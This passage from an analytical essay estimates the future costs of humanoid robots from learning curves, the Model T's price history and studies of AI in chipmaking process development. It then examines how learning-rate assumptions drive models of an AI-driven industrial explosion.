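- 39 kilograms of frame, battery and casing at $16 per kilogram, or about $620

The total is about $5,300. It would fall to $2,200 only if the actuators cost as little per kilogram as Chinese electric bicycles and the robot used half as much electronics. Todd's $2,000 is therefore possible, but it looks like a very good outcome rather than a middle estimate. About $2,000 to $6,000 seems more reasonable for a mature product made in very large numbers.

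Published forecasts for the next decade are much higher. The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) expects an advanced humanoid of 65 to 80 kilograms to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and a basic one of 30 to 40 kilograms for $8,000 to $10,000. *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*, from the investment bank William Blair, also gives $20,000 to $30,000 as manufacturing expands. These forecasts don't directly contradict Todd, whose lowest costs assume about a billion robots a year.

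Even a cost several times higher would hardly affect his conclusion that robots could undercut human workers. He assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, needs maintenance each year equal to a third of its cost, and uses about $0.03 of electricity an hour. A $2,000 robot then costs about $0.19 an hour to run, a $5,300 one $0.43 and a $20,000 one about $1.55, not counting the cost of running its AI. These costs are far below wages in rich countries, provided that the robot can do the work and lasts the full three years.

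### Precision and magnets

The main objection to the car comparison is that a kilogram of humanoid takes much more work to make than a kilogram of car. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple parts such as body panels, seats and glass. A humanoid has dozens of precisely machined joints and must be light and strong enough to keep its balance.

A reader who commented on Todd's original post suggested complex medical robots and the chambers of chipmaking machines as better comparisons. The reader said these are about the size of a humanoid and cost around $3 million each, and expected each humanoid to need lengthy calibration of its whole body. But these specialised machines sell in small numbers, so their prices are a better guide to what a humanoid costs before mass production than after it. Unitree already makes a walking robot, though a much less capable one, for a few thousandths of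 that sum.

Todd doubles $1,000 to $2,000, which allows for some of this extra work. At his figure of $6.70 per kilogram for a car, the materials and processing in an 80-kilogram robot would cost about $530, and $2,000 is nearly four times that. If a car costs $14 per kilogram, $2,000 is less than double the cost of the same weight of car. According to William Blair, actuators alone now account for more than half of a humanoid's build cost, so an allowance that small is hard to defend unless actuators become much cheaper.

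Joint motors also need strong magnets, usually made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. If each robot contains 2 kilograms of magnets at $60 per kilogram, its magnets would cost $120, a small part of the cost of even a $2,000 robot. But making a billion robots a year would take 2 million tonnes of magnets annually, many times what the world makes now. If a shortage raised the price fivefold, the magnets in each robot would cost $600.

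The same difficulty affects Todd's estimate of how many robots car factories could make. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, or 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. If converted factories could turn out half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million, which he rounds to a billion, perhaps in less than five years. But a plant that presses body panels can't cut precision gears without new machines. If each robot needs six planetary reducers, as Denain and Rivière assume, a billion robots would need 2,000 times the world's current output of those parts.

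### The Model T

Ford's Model T went through about the same number of doublings as Todd assumes for humanoids. Ford built roughly 10,000 in the first full year and had made more than 10 million by the mid-1920s. According to Haustein, the price of the touring version fell from $850 in 1909 to $310 in 1925. Adjusted for wholesale prices, it fell 76%, or about 13% per doubling. At that rate, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 humanoid down to about $24,000, rather than $10,000.

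O'Reilly's *Better, Simpler Strategy* gives a much smaller decline in production cost, from $1,300 in 1909 to $840 in 1926. Ford can't have sold cars for $310 that cost $840 to make, so these figures must be in the dollars of some other year. Even so, a cost decline of about a third is hard to reconcile with a 76% fall in the real price, unless Ford's margin shrank enormously. Haustein's labour figures support the larger decline, with hours per car falling from 120 to 41 between 1909 and 1925. But O'Reilly reports that Ford's wages tripled, which would have left labour spending per car about the same.

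The decline ended when buyers wanted a different car. Competitors offered closed bodies and more comfort, while Ford had built its factories around one design. Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927 and closed its main assembly lines for months to prepare for the Model A. In their 1974 article *Limits of the learning curve*, listed on AcaWiki, Abernathy and Wayne used Ford's experience to argue that concentrating on making one product ever cheaper makes it harder for a company to change that product.

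In Haustein's data, the Model A cost nearly 50% more than the last Model T, but it was a third heavier and 60% more powerful. Ford's small cars were never again as cheap per kilogram as the Model T. By 1981 their real price per kilogram was almost three times as high as in 1925. Labour hours per car had barely changed since 1929, although Ford had built tens of millions more cars. Buyers got much better cars instead, with over two and a half times as much power per tonne. Humanoid prices could level off in the same way, and much earlier, if buyers keep asking for more capable robots.

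## AI in chip and factory engineering: whether it could raise learning rates

The learning rates discussed so far come from factories where people did nearly all the engineering. AI systems that were better than people at finding and fixing faults might reduce costs more for the same amount of production. Most of the measured evidence comes from chipmaking, where engineers run many expensive experiments and can measure the results precisely.

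### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues had engineers and algorithms compete to develop one chipmaking step at the lowest cost. The step was a plasma etch, which uses electrically charged gas to cut a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Competitors chose values for 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and the hole had to meet six targets, including depth and width. The researchers work at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines.

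The game ran on a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. A recipe picked at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three senior and three junior. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior engineers to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer met the targets for $105,000. The engineers improved their results quickly at first, then slowed down as they tried to satisfy all six measures at once. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices.

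The three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next recipe. Each made 100 attempts, starting with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one slow attempt continue, and it met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little guidance, and a later one added the cost of experiments that helped little. The engineer knew enough physics to avoid hopeless recipes at the start,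 but an algorithm that changed many settings at once did better near the target.

The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 per recipe, while the engineers tested four at a time on average, at about $1,250 per recipe. The combined result is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found the best handover point by trying five, whereas a laboratory would have to guess it in advance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* reports that Lam has begun to use the method on real wafers.

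Cheaper experiments alone would barely lower the cost of a chip. A chip needs hundreds of processing steps, nearly half of which use plasma. If cheaper experiments saved $53,000 on each of 250 steps, the total would be about $13 million, or 0.05% of the $28 to $30 billion that Bajarin estimates a leading-edge factory costs. Reaching a high yield sooner is worth far more. In a factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each, one percentage point of yield is worth about $180 million a year.

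### Results from 2025 and 2026

Unlike the algorithms in Lam's game, which had no built-in information about etching, language models learn a good deal of physics and chemistry in training. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process*, tested agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one thin layer at a time. The agents had to work out how long to expose the wafer to each of two gases. They usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts, and half of their answers came within 2% of the ideal growth per cycle.

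Repeated runs gave quite different answers, however. When Yanguas-Gil added a fault that kept the film growing as long as the gas flowed, the o3 agent identified it in only 14 of 30 runs. Yanguas-Gil concluded that the agents have no significant advantage over simpler algorithms for routine tuning of this kind.

A language model did much better in lithography, where light prints the circuit pattern through a mask. The light blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the mask to compensate, using correction recipes that can contain thousands of local rules. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit such recipes for 20 small areas of a chip, with ten trials for each. On average, the worst edge-position error fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. Bayesian optimisation, which can only adjust settings chosen beforehand, lowered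 the error only to 17.9 and 21.8.

The system also keeps notes on what each trial showed and consults them before the next one. When it could not revise these notes, its final error was 8.1 nanometres on the first layer and 16.1 on the second. Learning more from each trial therefore helped a lot on one layer and very little on the other. A commercial lithography program calculated all these errors, and no wafers were printed to check them.

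The largest claimed saving in process development comes from *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025). The method found an etching recipe in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. It trains one neural network to imitate the machine and another to work backwards from the desired result to a recipe.

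This comparison is weak. The figures for the other two methods come from Kanarik and colleagues, while Gu and colleagues used their own simulated data. The count of five iterations also excludes the data used to train the first network. Gu and colleagues' final tuning depends on how the result responds to a small change in each setting. A simulator can calculate that, but a real machine might need an extra experiment for each of the 11 settings, in which case five iterations would take about 60 experiments.

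Language models have done less well against people in laboratory chemistry. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a 25-variable search for a better catalyst, in which a team of experts and a language model each had 160 experiments. The experts' catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs of the model, which searched too narrowly and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The same paper cites a study in which Bayesian optimisation worked better when a language model suggested the early experiments, which was the engineer's job in Lam's game.

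People can also learn from the results of an automated search. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers used one to derive rules for growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A person who followed the resulting strategy by hand nearly matched the search's best film in 58 runs. Factories could share such rules, which would extend the benefit to sites that did not run the search.

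There is much less public evidence from working factories, partly because chipmakers keep their yields secret. *EPreNet* describes models that use sensor readings or images to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. But none of these studies follows a commercial product long enough to measure a learning rate.

### A one-time saving or a steeper curve

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up economic growth, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, have debated how superintelligent AI would change the learning curve. Kokotajlo argued that superintelligent AI would halve a cost in fewer doublings of production, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. Davidson replied that learning more from every unit would lower cost once and leave the curve's slope unchanged.

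Suppose AI learns k times as much from each unit as people do. Cumulative production x then has the effect of kx, so

c = c₁ · (kx)^(−w) = k^(−w) · c₁ · x^(−w)

The factor k^(−w) does not depend on how much the factory makes. At a learning rate of 20%, learning ten times as much per unit gives a factor of 0.48, so cost falls by about half, as it would after 3.3 extra doublings. Each later doubling still cuts cost by 20%. The table compares this with a rise in the learning rate to 30% and shows costs as a share of the starting level.

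| Doublings of cumulative production | 20% rate, no change | 20% rate, ten times the learning per unit | 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 38% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| 6 | 26.2% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 5.1% | 2.8% |

The steeper curve gives a lower cost than the one-time saving from just before the sixth doubling. After ten doublings, cost on the steeper curve is nearly four times lower than with no change and 1.8 times lower than with the one-time saving.

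Whether a steeper slope or a one-time gain matters more therefore depends on the number of doublings ahead. Ten doublings from the end of 2025 would bring the total number of humanoids built to about 21 million, which a large expansion could reach. Planetary reducers have far fewer doublings ahead, so a steeper slope would hardly affect their cost, but a one-time gain could still halve it.

Davidson's projected saving might be slightly delayed. He estimated that if cumulative production doubled after the switch to AI, effective experience would grow 20-fold. That requires AI to learn ten times as much from past production as well as new, perhaps by using factory records. If it learns more only from new units, effective experience grows 11-fold (1 + 10), and cost falls to 46% of its starting level instead of 38%. After three doublings of cumulative production, the difference in cost is negligible.

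Kokotajlo asked what would happen if ten-year-olds ran a robot factory. On Davidson's account, they might need to build ten times as many robots as adults to reach the same cost, but would then follow the same curve. Davidson answered that the children would probably get stuck early, and perhaps never make a working robot. This suggested to both of them that people may eventually reach a cost plateau, and that superintelligent AI may reach a lower one or plateau later.

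If AI lowers the minimum cost that a product can reach, it can appear to raise the learning rate even when the cost above that minimum falls no faster. Suppose human engineers can never remove 20% of a product's original cost, while AI can reduce that floor to 5%, and the rest falls by 20% per doubling of cumulative output in both cases. After ten doublings, cost is 29% of its original level with human engineers and 15% with AI. The next doubling cuts cost by 6% with human engineers and 13% with AI.

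Davidson's main objection to a permanently steeper slope was that AI's learning advantage per unit produced would have to keep growing. If people stayed on a 20% curve and AI followed a 30% one, then after ten doublings AI would need to have learned 63 times as much as people from the same production, and after 17 doublings over 1,000 times as much. Kokotajlo thought such ratios were possible. He argued that modern engineers can use physics to build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures.

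The bridge shows how costs can be low without a steep learning curve. If the first bridge works, little remains to learn, so later ones get only slightly cheaper, as with the carefully planned aircraft in the Boeing study. AI could therefore greatly lower costs even as the measured learning rate fell.

Davidson partly agreed with Kokotajlo, accepting that AI might find much better ways to organise research and that a very large gain of this kind could arrive gradually and look like a steeper curve for a while.

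### What could change the slope

The model of linked parts described above for reactors helps to separate the two effects. In an earlier version of it, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give the long-run relation between cost and the number of attempted improvements t as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of parts that change together, and γ measures how quickly better versions of a part become rarer as its cost falls. If AI makes ten times as many attempts for each unit produced, cost drops once, as Davidson expects, but the learning curve's slope changes only if γ or d changes. With γ equal to 1, a redesign that cuts d from three to two raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%.

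AI might therefore steepen the learning curve by designing products whose parts depend less on one another. It might also lower γ, which McNerney and colleagues say depends partly on how effective inventors are. Their model assumes random trial and error. They acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better but don't estimate by how much.

Kokotajlo also predicted that car companies would have different slopes. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn 1995) cites a survey of 200 studies that found that the slope depends on a firm's behavior as well as its technology. This partly supports Kokotajlo, but Davidson had already agreed that slopes could differ for a while, and a record that covers only a few doublings can't show whether the difference lasts. Irwin and Klenow, however, found that Japanese memory makers learned at about the same rate as others.

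It seems better to assume a one-time gain, because that requires only that AI get more from each experiment. The gains measured so far are well short of tenfold, and Lam's combined method halved the cost of development. If halving the cost of experiments doubled what a factory learned from each unit, and all its learning came from such experiments, unit cost would fall once by 20%, as much as it would from one extra doubling of cumulative production.

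### Slow experiments and noisy results

AI could help most where a factory has too few engineers. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields improve through engineers' deliberate work, not through volume alone. New processes slow the improvement of existing ones by drawing away scarce engineers. With enough AI engineers, every process could have its own team, and the factory would then run short of wafers and machine time.

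Faster thinking shortens only part of an experiment. If planning takes three days and the machines take seven, instant planning saves 30% of the time. Yield experiments can take much longer. Bohn describes how engineers process half a batch of wafers in a new way and compare the two halves at the end of production. If a wafer spends three months in the factory and each experiment depends on the last, engineers can complete only four a year. They can run many experiments side by side, but these use up wafers and can't build on one another's results.

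Yields also vary for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Bohn examined five chip plants and found that in all but one, engineers had more than a 20% chance of overlooking a real yield improvement of 3%. The number of wafers a reliable test needs is proportional to

(σ/δ)²

where σ is the usual variation between wafers and δ the improvement. If yields vary by 10 percentage points, engineers need about 140 wafers for each method to detect a 3-point gain four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A 1-point gain takes over 1,200. Most improvements after a product's first year are in the range of 0.5 to 3%, according to Bohn, so experiments become more expensive just as the gains shrink. Better statistics can avoid wasting data, but can't recover information that the wafers don't contain.

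Reliability takes longer still to establish. A common stress test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Heat speeds up ageing, but engineers have to know by how much, and a new material may fail in a way nobody has seen before. For this reason, buyers of silver-free solar modules want five years of field data.

Products made in small numbers offer few chances to learn. A company that finishes two reactors a year gets only two results. AI could study both projects in far more detail than people can, but the company would still have to build the next reactor to find out whether the AI's changes worked.

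### Simulation and better sensors

Cheap simulations can replace some of the slow experiments. A run of Lam's simulator took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. Renting those cores for that long costs well under a dollar, while an experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000. An AI system could try thousands of recipes in simulation and send only the best to the factory.

The difficulty with simulation is accuracy. An abstract for a talk on Lam's game, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, calls the simulated data useful even though they are "not precisely predictive". According to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, rigorous models of the light-sensitive coating on a wafer are slow to compute, and simplified ones are a practical alternative. For etching, manufacturers widely use models fitted to experimental data, which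 they must first collect. Simulation can probably do much of the rough tuning, but fine-tuning will still need real wafers because small model errors matter most near the target.

Better sensors let engineers learn more from the wafers a factory already makes. Factories have traditionally measured only a sample of them. *Artificial-Neural-Network-Driven Innovations in Time-Varying Process Diagnosis of Low-K Oxide Deposition* reports that sampling has become less reliable as the number of process steps has grown, and recommends sensors that record what happens inside the machine during processing. If such data let engineers account for half of the variation between wafers, reducing σ from 10 points to 5, the test for a 3-point gain would need about 35 wafers for each method instead of 140. Four times as much learning per unit would lower cost by 36% at a learning rate of 20%. This too would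 be a one-time saving, because a factory that already measures every wafer can't repeat the change.

Simulation could have a more lasting effect because AI can keep using it to find improvements without waiting for more production. If cumulative production doubles every year and experience lowers cost by 20% with each doubling, simulation research would have to lower cost by a further 12.5% a year to produce an apparent learning rate of 30%. That extra decline would not depend on making more units, so it could continue even in years when the factory made nothing.

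## Learning-rate assumptions in models of an industrial explosion

Once robots can build robots, cheaper robots mean faster growth, because the same output pays for more new machines. A model of an industrial explosion therefore needs both the initial doubling time of the robot population and the learning rate, which is how much cheaper robots become with each doubling.

### From a year to a few hours

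Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate both numbers in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

They estimate the starting speed in two ways, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to run them. American factories produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so they would need about two years to pay for a second set of factories. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. They also consider a robot that works day and night as well as a very productive person. It would do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen the doubling time, and cheaper cognitive labour would shorten it again, to about a year. (One passage in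 their appendix says "a few years" instead.)

The acceleration comes from a simple relation. If a robot produces goods worth v a year and costs c to make, and all the output pays for new robots, the population grows at the rate

g = v / c

Halving the cost doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost halves. If n doublings halve the cost, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/n), so their estimates imply learning rates between 50% and 13%. They count robots in existence instead of cumulative production, which makes no difference when growth is steady.

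Davidson and Hadshar then extrapolate to the largest number of robots the Earth could support. By their count, factories have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, while 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots that each use as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If cost halves every five doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to about six days. If cost halves every three doublings, the doubling time falls to nine hours, and if it halves with every doubling, to a fraction of a second. They take days or weeks as the practical limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

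A billionfold expansion takes about 30 doublings, over which even a low learning rate of 10% would cut the doubling time from a year to about 15 days. The result depends much more on whether the same relation holds throughout the expansion than on the learning rate. Solar panels, which have one of the longest records of any product, have gone through only about 23 doublings since 1976.

### Where the range of one to five comes from

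Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable experience curve for robots, so they looked at other industries. They used data from Nagy and colleagues, ARK Invest's robot figure, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research productivity. The table adds the learning rate that each of their figures implies.

| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Implied learning rate | Source |
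|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest |

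The figures from Bloom and colleagues concern doublings of research effort, not of output. Their equation is

(dA/dt) / A = α · A^(−β) · S

where A is the level of technology, S the research effort in a given year and α a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Integrating the equation gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβ · R

where R is all the research done since the starting date. Once R is large, A grows in proportion to R^(1/β). This has the same form as Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production, and β is the number of doublings of research that double productivity.

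In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference and assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. If research doubled only once for every two doublings of robots, the figure for the whole economy would rise from 3 to 6, and the implied learning rate would fall to 11%. If AI made research double three times for each doubling of robots, the figure would be 1 and the learning rate 50%. The same β is compatible with both, so β alone does not determine how much cheaper robots get when factories make more of them.

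Moore's law shows how misleading the substitution can be. According to Bloom and colleagues, chip technology improved by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. If this β described a learning curve, each doubling of chip production would cut costs by 97%. Transistor production grew far faster than research, so each halving of cost must have taken much more than 0.2 doublings of output.

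The estimates of β are also uncertain. The 2017 version of the paper gives 3.4 for the whole economy. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports 2.5 or 2.6 when research spending is adjusted for wages in other ways. For individual crops, the 2017 estimates range from 2.5 to 7.2, except for one measure of cotton, which shows research becoming more productive.

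Without these rows, the range is based only on ARK's robot figure and the data of Nagy and colleagues. In that data, halving a cost takes one to ten doublings, depending on the industry, and fitted curves tend to overstate learning. Unitree's accounts suggest a learning rate of 8 to 18% for its humanoids, which means halving the cost would take three and a half to eight doublings. Five doublings therefore looks more like a middle estimate than a cautious one.

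### How the learning rate changes the timetable

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes (1 − L) times as long as the one before, where L is the learning rate. The time for n doublings is

t(n) = T · [1 + (1 − L) + … + (1 − L)^(n−1)] = T · [1 − (1 − L)^n] / L

As n increases, (1 − L)^n approaches zero and the total approaches T/L. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into that time. With a first doubling of one year:

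| Learning rate | First three doublings | First ten doublings | Length of the tenth | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 10.0 years | 1 year | no limit |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 6.5 years | 4.6 months | 10 years |
| 20% | 2.4 years | 4.5 years | 7 weeks | 5 years |
| 50% | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2 years |

The calculation keeps the growth rate constant within each doubling. If cost fell continuously, the totals in the last column would be 9.5, 4.5 and 1.4 years.

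The learning rate matters little at first. Raising it from 10% to 20% makes an eightfold increase in robots happen only about three months sooner. The starting speed matters from the beginning. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, every time in the table would double. A one-time gain from AI, which Davidson thought more likely than a steeper curve, would also raise the starting speed. If it halved the cost of robots, ten doublings at a 20% learning rate would take about 2.2 years instead of 4.5.

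### Why growth can't reach the end point

An infinite number of doublings would need an infinite number of robots, and the Earth's supply of sunlight would stop growth long before that. The time needed to build things would slow it sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes a simple model of this delay. If every new machine takes a time τ to start work, then

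g = a · e^(−gτ)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. Faster growth makes each month of waiting more costly, so the delay takes back part of every gain.

Halving the cost of machines doubles the growth rate only while the delay is short compared with the doubling time. If the doubling time would be one year without delays, a three-month delay raises it to 14 months. If machines then become ten times cheaper, the doubling time falls to 2.6 months, compared with 1.2 months without the delay. If they become a hundred times cheaper, it falls to 30 days, compared with less than four days without the delay.

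A cost floor has a different effect. Suppose a tenth of today's cost never falls and the rest follows the learning curve. The time for n doublings becomes

t(n) = T · {0.1n + 0.9 · [1 − (1 − L)^n] / L}

The doubling time can now never fall below T/10, or about five weeks if the first doubling takes a year. Growth settles into ordinary exponential growth at that pace, and the end point disappears. The floor has little effect on the first ten doublings at a 20% learning rate, which take 5.0 years instead of 4.5. It matters much more over the 30 doublings that Davidson and Hadshar consider:

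| Learning rate | 30 doublings without a floor | 30 doublings with a floor at a tenth of today's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 years | 11.6 years |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 4.8 years |

The floor costs the most time at the highest learning rate, because cost gets close to it sooner.

### Yearly doubling with no learning

Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year, even without any fall in costs.

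He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The calculation is easiest to see for an economy with one industry. If a dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and services and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires b dollars of capital, the fastest possible growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / b

Suppose that, for each dollar of annual output, an industry spends 45 cents on materials and services and 7 cents on replacing capital, and needs 60 cents of capital. The remaining 48 cents can pay for new capital, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.48/0.60, or 0.8 a year, and doubles in about ten months. The full model makes the same calculation for 398 industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery's share is 16 times what it is today and construction's share is four times what it is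 today.

Binder adds robots and computing to the list of things the economy has to build. His central case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these doubling times, in years:

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | Central cost of robots and chips | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
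| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder writes in his August 2026 essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in the table he had revised in May, the higher cost lengthens the doubling time by about 70% when plants run around the clock. Growth would still be extremely fast by any historical standard, and the slowdown is much smaller than in Forethought's calculation, where a tenfold rise in cost makes each doubling take ten times as long.

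The difference arises because robots and chips are a small part of what the economy has to build. Even if they cost nothing, the doubling time would fall only from 0.88 to 0.81 years. Halving their cost would therefore raise the growth rate by about 4%, not 100%. The relation g = v/c holds only if c includes factories, machine tools, power plants and everything else that goes into making a robot. Davidson and Hadshar name this problem as a big uncertainty in their estimate.

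A learning curve for humanoids would matter more if the first capable ones were very expensive. If robots and chips started at ten times their central cost and learning brought them down to it, the doubling time would fall from 1.5 to 0.88 years. Reducing the cost of the robots further would have almost no effect.

Binder's central estimate of a 0.88-year doubling time leaves out several things that slow growth. The doubling time rises to 1.2 years if mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, and if equipment takes one month to start work and buildings take six. If people also consume part of the output, it could be about 2.2 years. With an initial doubling time of 2.2 years and a 20% learning rate, the end point T/L would be 11 years away instead of five.

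Today's economy also couldn't start growing at the maximum rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Technology doesn't change in his model, and growth speeds up because more of the economy has switched to making capital goods. Applying g = v/c to these doubling times would therefore wrongly imply that costs had halved after one doubling, which is a learning rate of 50%.

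### Models in which research lowers costs

Two economic models of AI automation have no learning curve for production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) attributes technical progress to research, so hardware improves when researchers find better designs, regardless of how many units factories have made. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are stronger than the diminishing returns to new ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields produce a singularity, in which growth becomes unbounded, within six years.

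A simplified version with one field shows what replaces the learning rate. If research effort rises in proportion to A^φ as technology improves, the equation of Bloom and colleagues becomes

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(φ−β)

Growth accelerates if φ is greater than β. If AI did all the research, and each doubling of technology doubled the research that a fixed budget could buy, φ would be 1. Growth would then accelerate for chips, where β is 0.2, but not for the economy as a whole, where β is about 3.

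Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also makes hardware more efficient through research, but only up to a physical limit that users can set. It includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add chips or other capital quickly, so a surge in investment raises the cost of expansion at first, whereas a learning curve would lower it. *GATE* leaves out productivity improvements that don't come from AI, so better ways of building factories or machine tools don't speed up growth in the model.

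### One curve for all capital

If c in Forethought's calculation stands for the cost of all capital, the number of doublings must also change. The 30 doublings start from fewer than 100,000 humanoids, but the world already has an enormous stock of factories, machines and power plants. Davidson and Hadshar say elsewhere in their note that world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the capital stock grew in proportion, it would double only 10 to 13 times. With cost halving every three doublings, the doubling time would then fall from a year to between two and a half and five weeks, instead of to nine hours. With cost halving every five doublings, the doubling time would fall to two to three months.

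Buildings may also have a flatter learning curve than machines. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction makes up about 49% of the capital in the American tables. Suppose the other 51% gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, the economy keeps needing both in the same proportions, and the first doubling takes a year. The result then depends heavily on what happens to construction costs:

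| Construction's learning rate | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as for machines | 39 days | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 4 months | 6.2 years |
| None | 6.5 months | 7.2 years |
| −5% | 10 months | 8.4 years |

If construction never gets cheaper, the growth rate can at most double, however cheap machines become. If construction gets 5% more expensive with each doubling, growth speeds up for six doublings and then slows down. Experience with building reactors makes it plausible that costs will stay flat or rise for large projects on difficult sites. Warehouses and simple factories are much easier to standardise, and robots could make more of these buildings' parts in factories, so a learning rate of zero for all construction is probably too pessimistic.

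Depletion pushes up mining costs as output grows, because miners use the best deposits first. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that it would fall to about 0.15% if the economy grew tenfold, and that each tonne of copper would then need 3.3 times as much mining capital. This is a negative learning rate, with capital per tonne rising about 43% each time the economy doubles. Yet even a fivefold rise in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.78 a year, because these mines are a small part of the economy. A sector with a negative learning rate slows overall growth substantially only if it is, or becomes, a large part of the economy.

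Energy costs significantly affect the estimated speed of growth. Binder estimates that fourfold growth would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. An economy that ran on solar panels and batteries instead would double in about 1.5 years, compared with 0.88 years for one that could keep using fossil fuels at today's cost. That estimate uses projected costs for 2030, so it already assumes some future savings. Solar panels and batteries have steep, well-documented experience curves, and further learning could shorten the doubling time. The wires, substations and land for a larger grid would not necessarily get cheaper as well.

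The history of American capital as a whole gives little support for a single learning curve. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for earlier economies and finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because industry now needs more capital per unit of output. If capital had followed a 20% learning curve and nothing else had changed, three doublings of cumulative production would have nearly doubled the rate. The rate fell because labour was expensive and manufacturers kept replacing workers with more equipment, not because they got worse at making machines. Robots would remove that motive, and Binder estimates that a mix of past and present production methods, with better management and no offices for human staff, could double output every four to eight months. Most of that gain would come once, when factories changed their methods, rather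 than with each later doubling.
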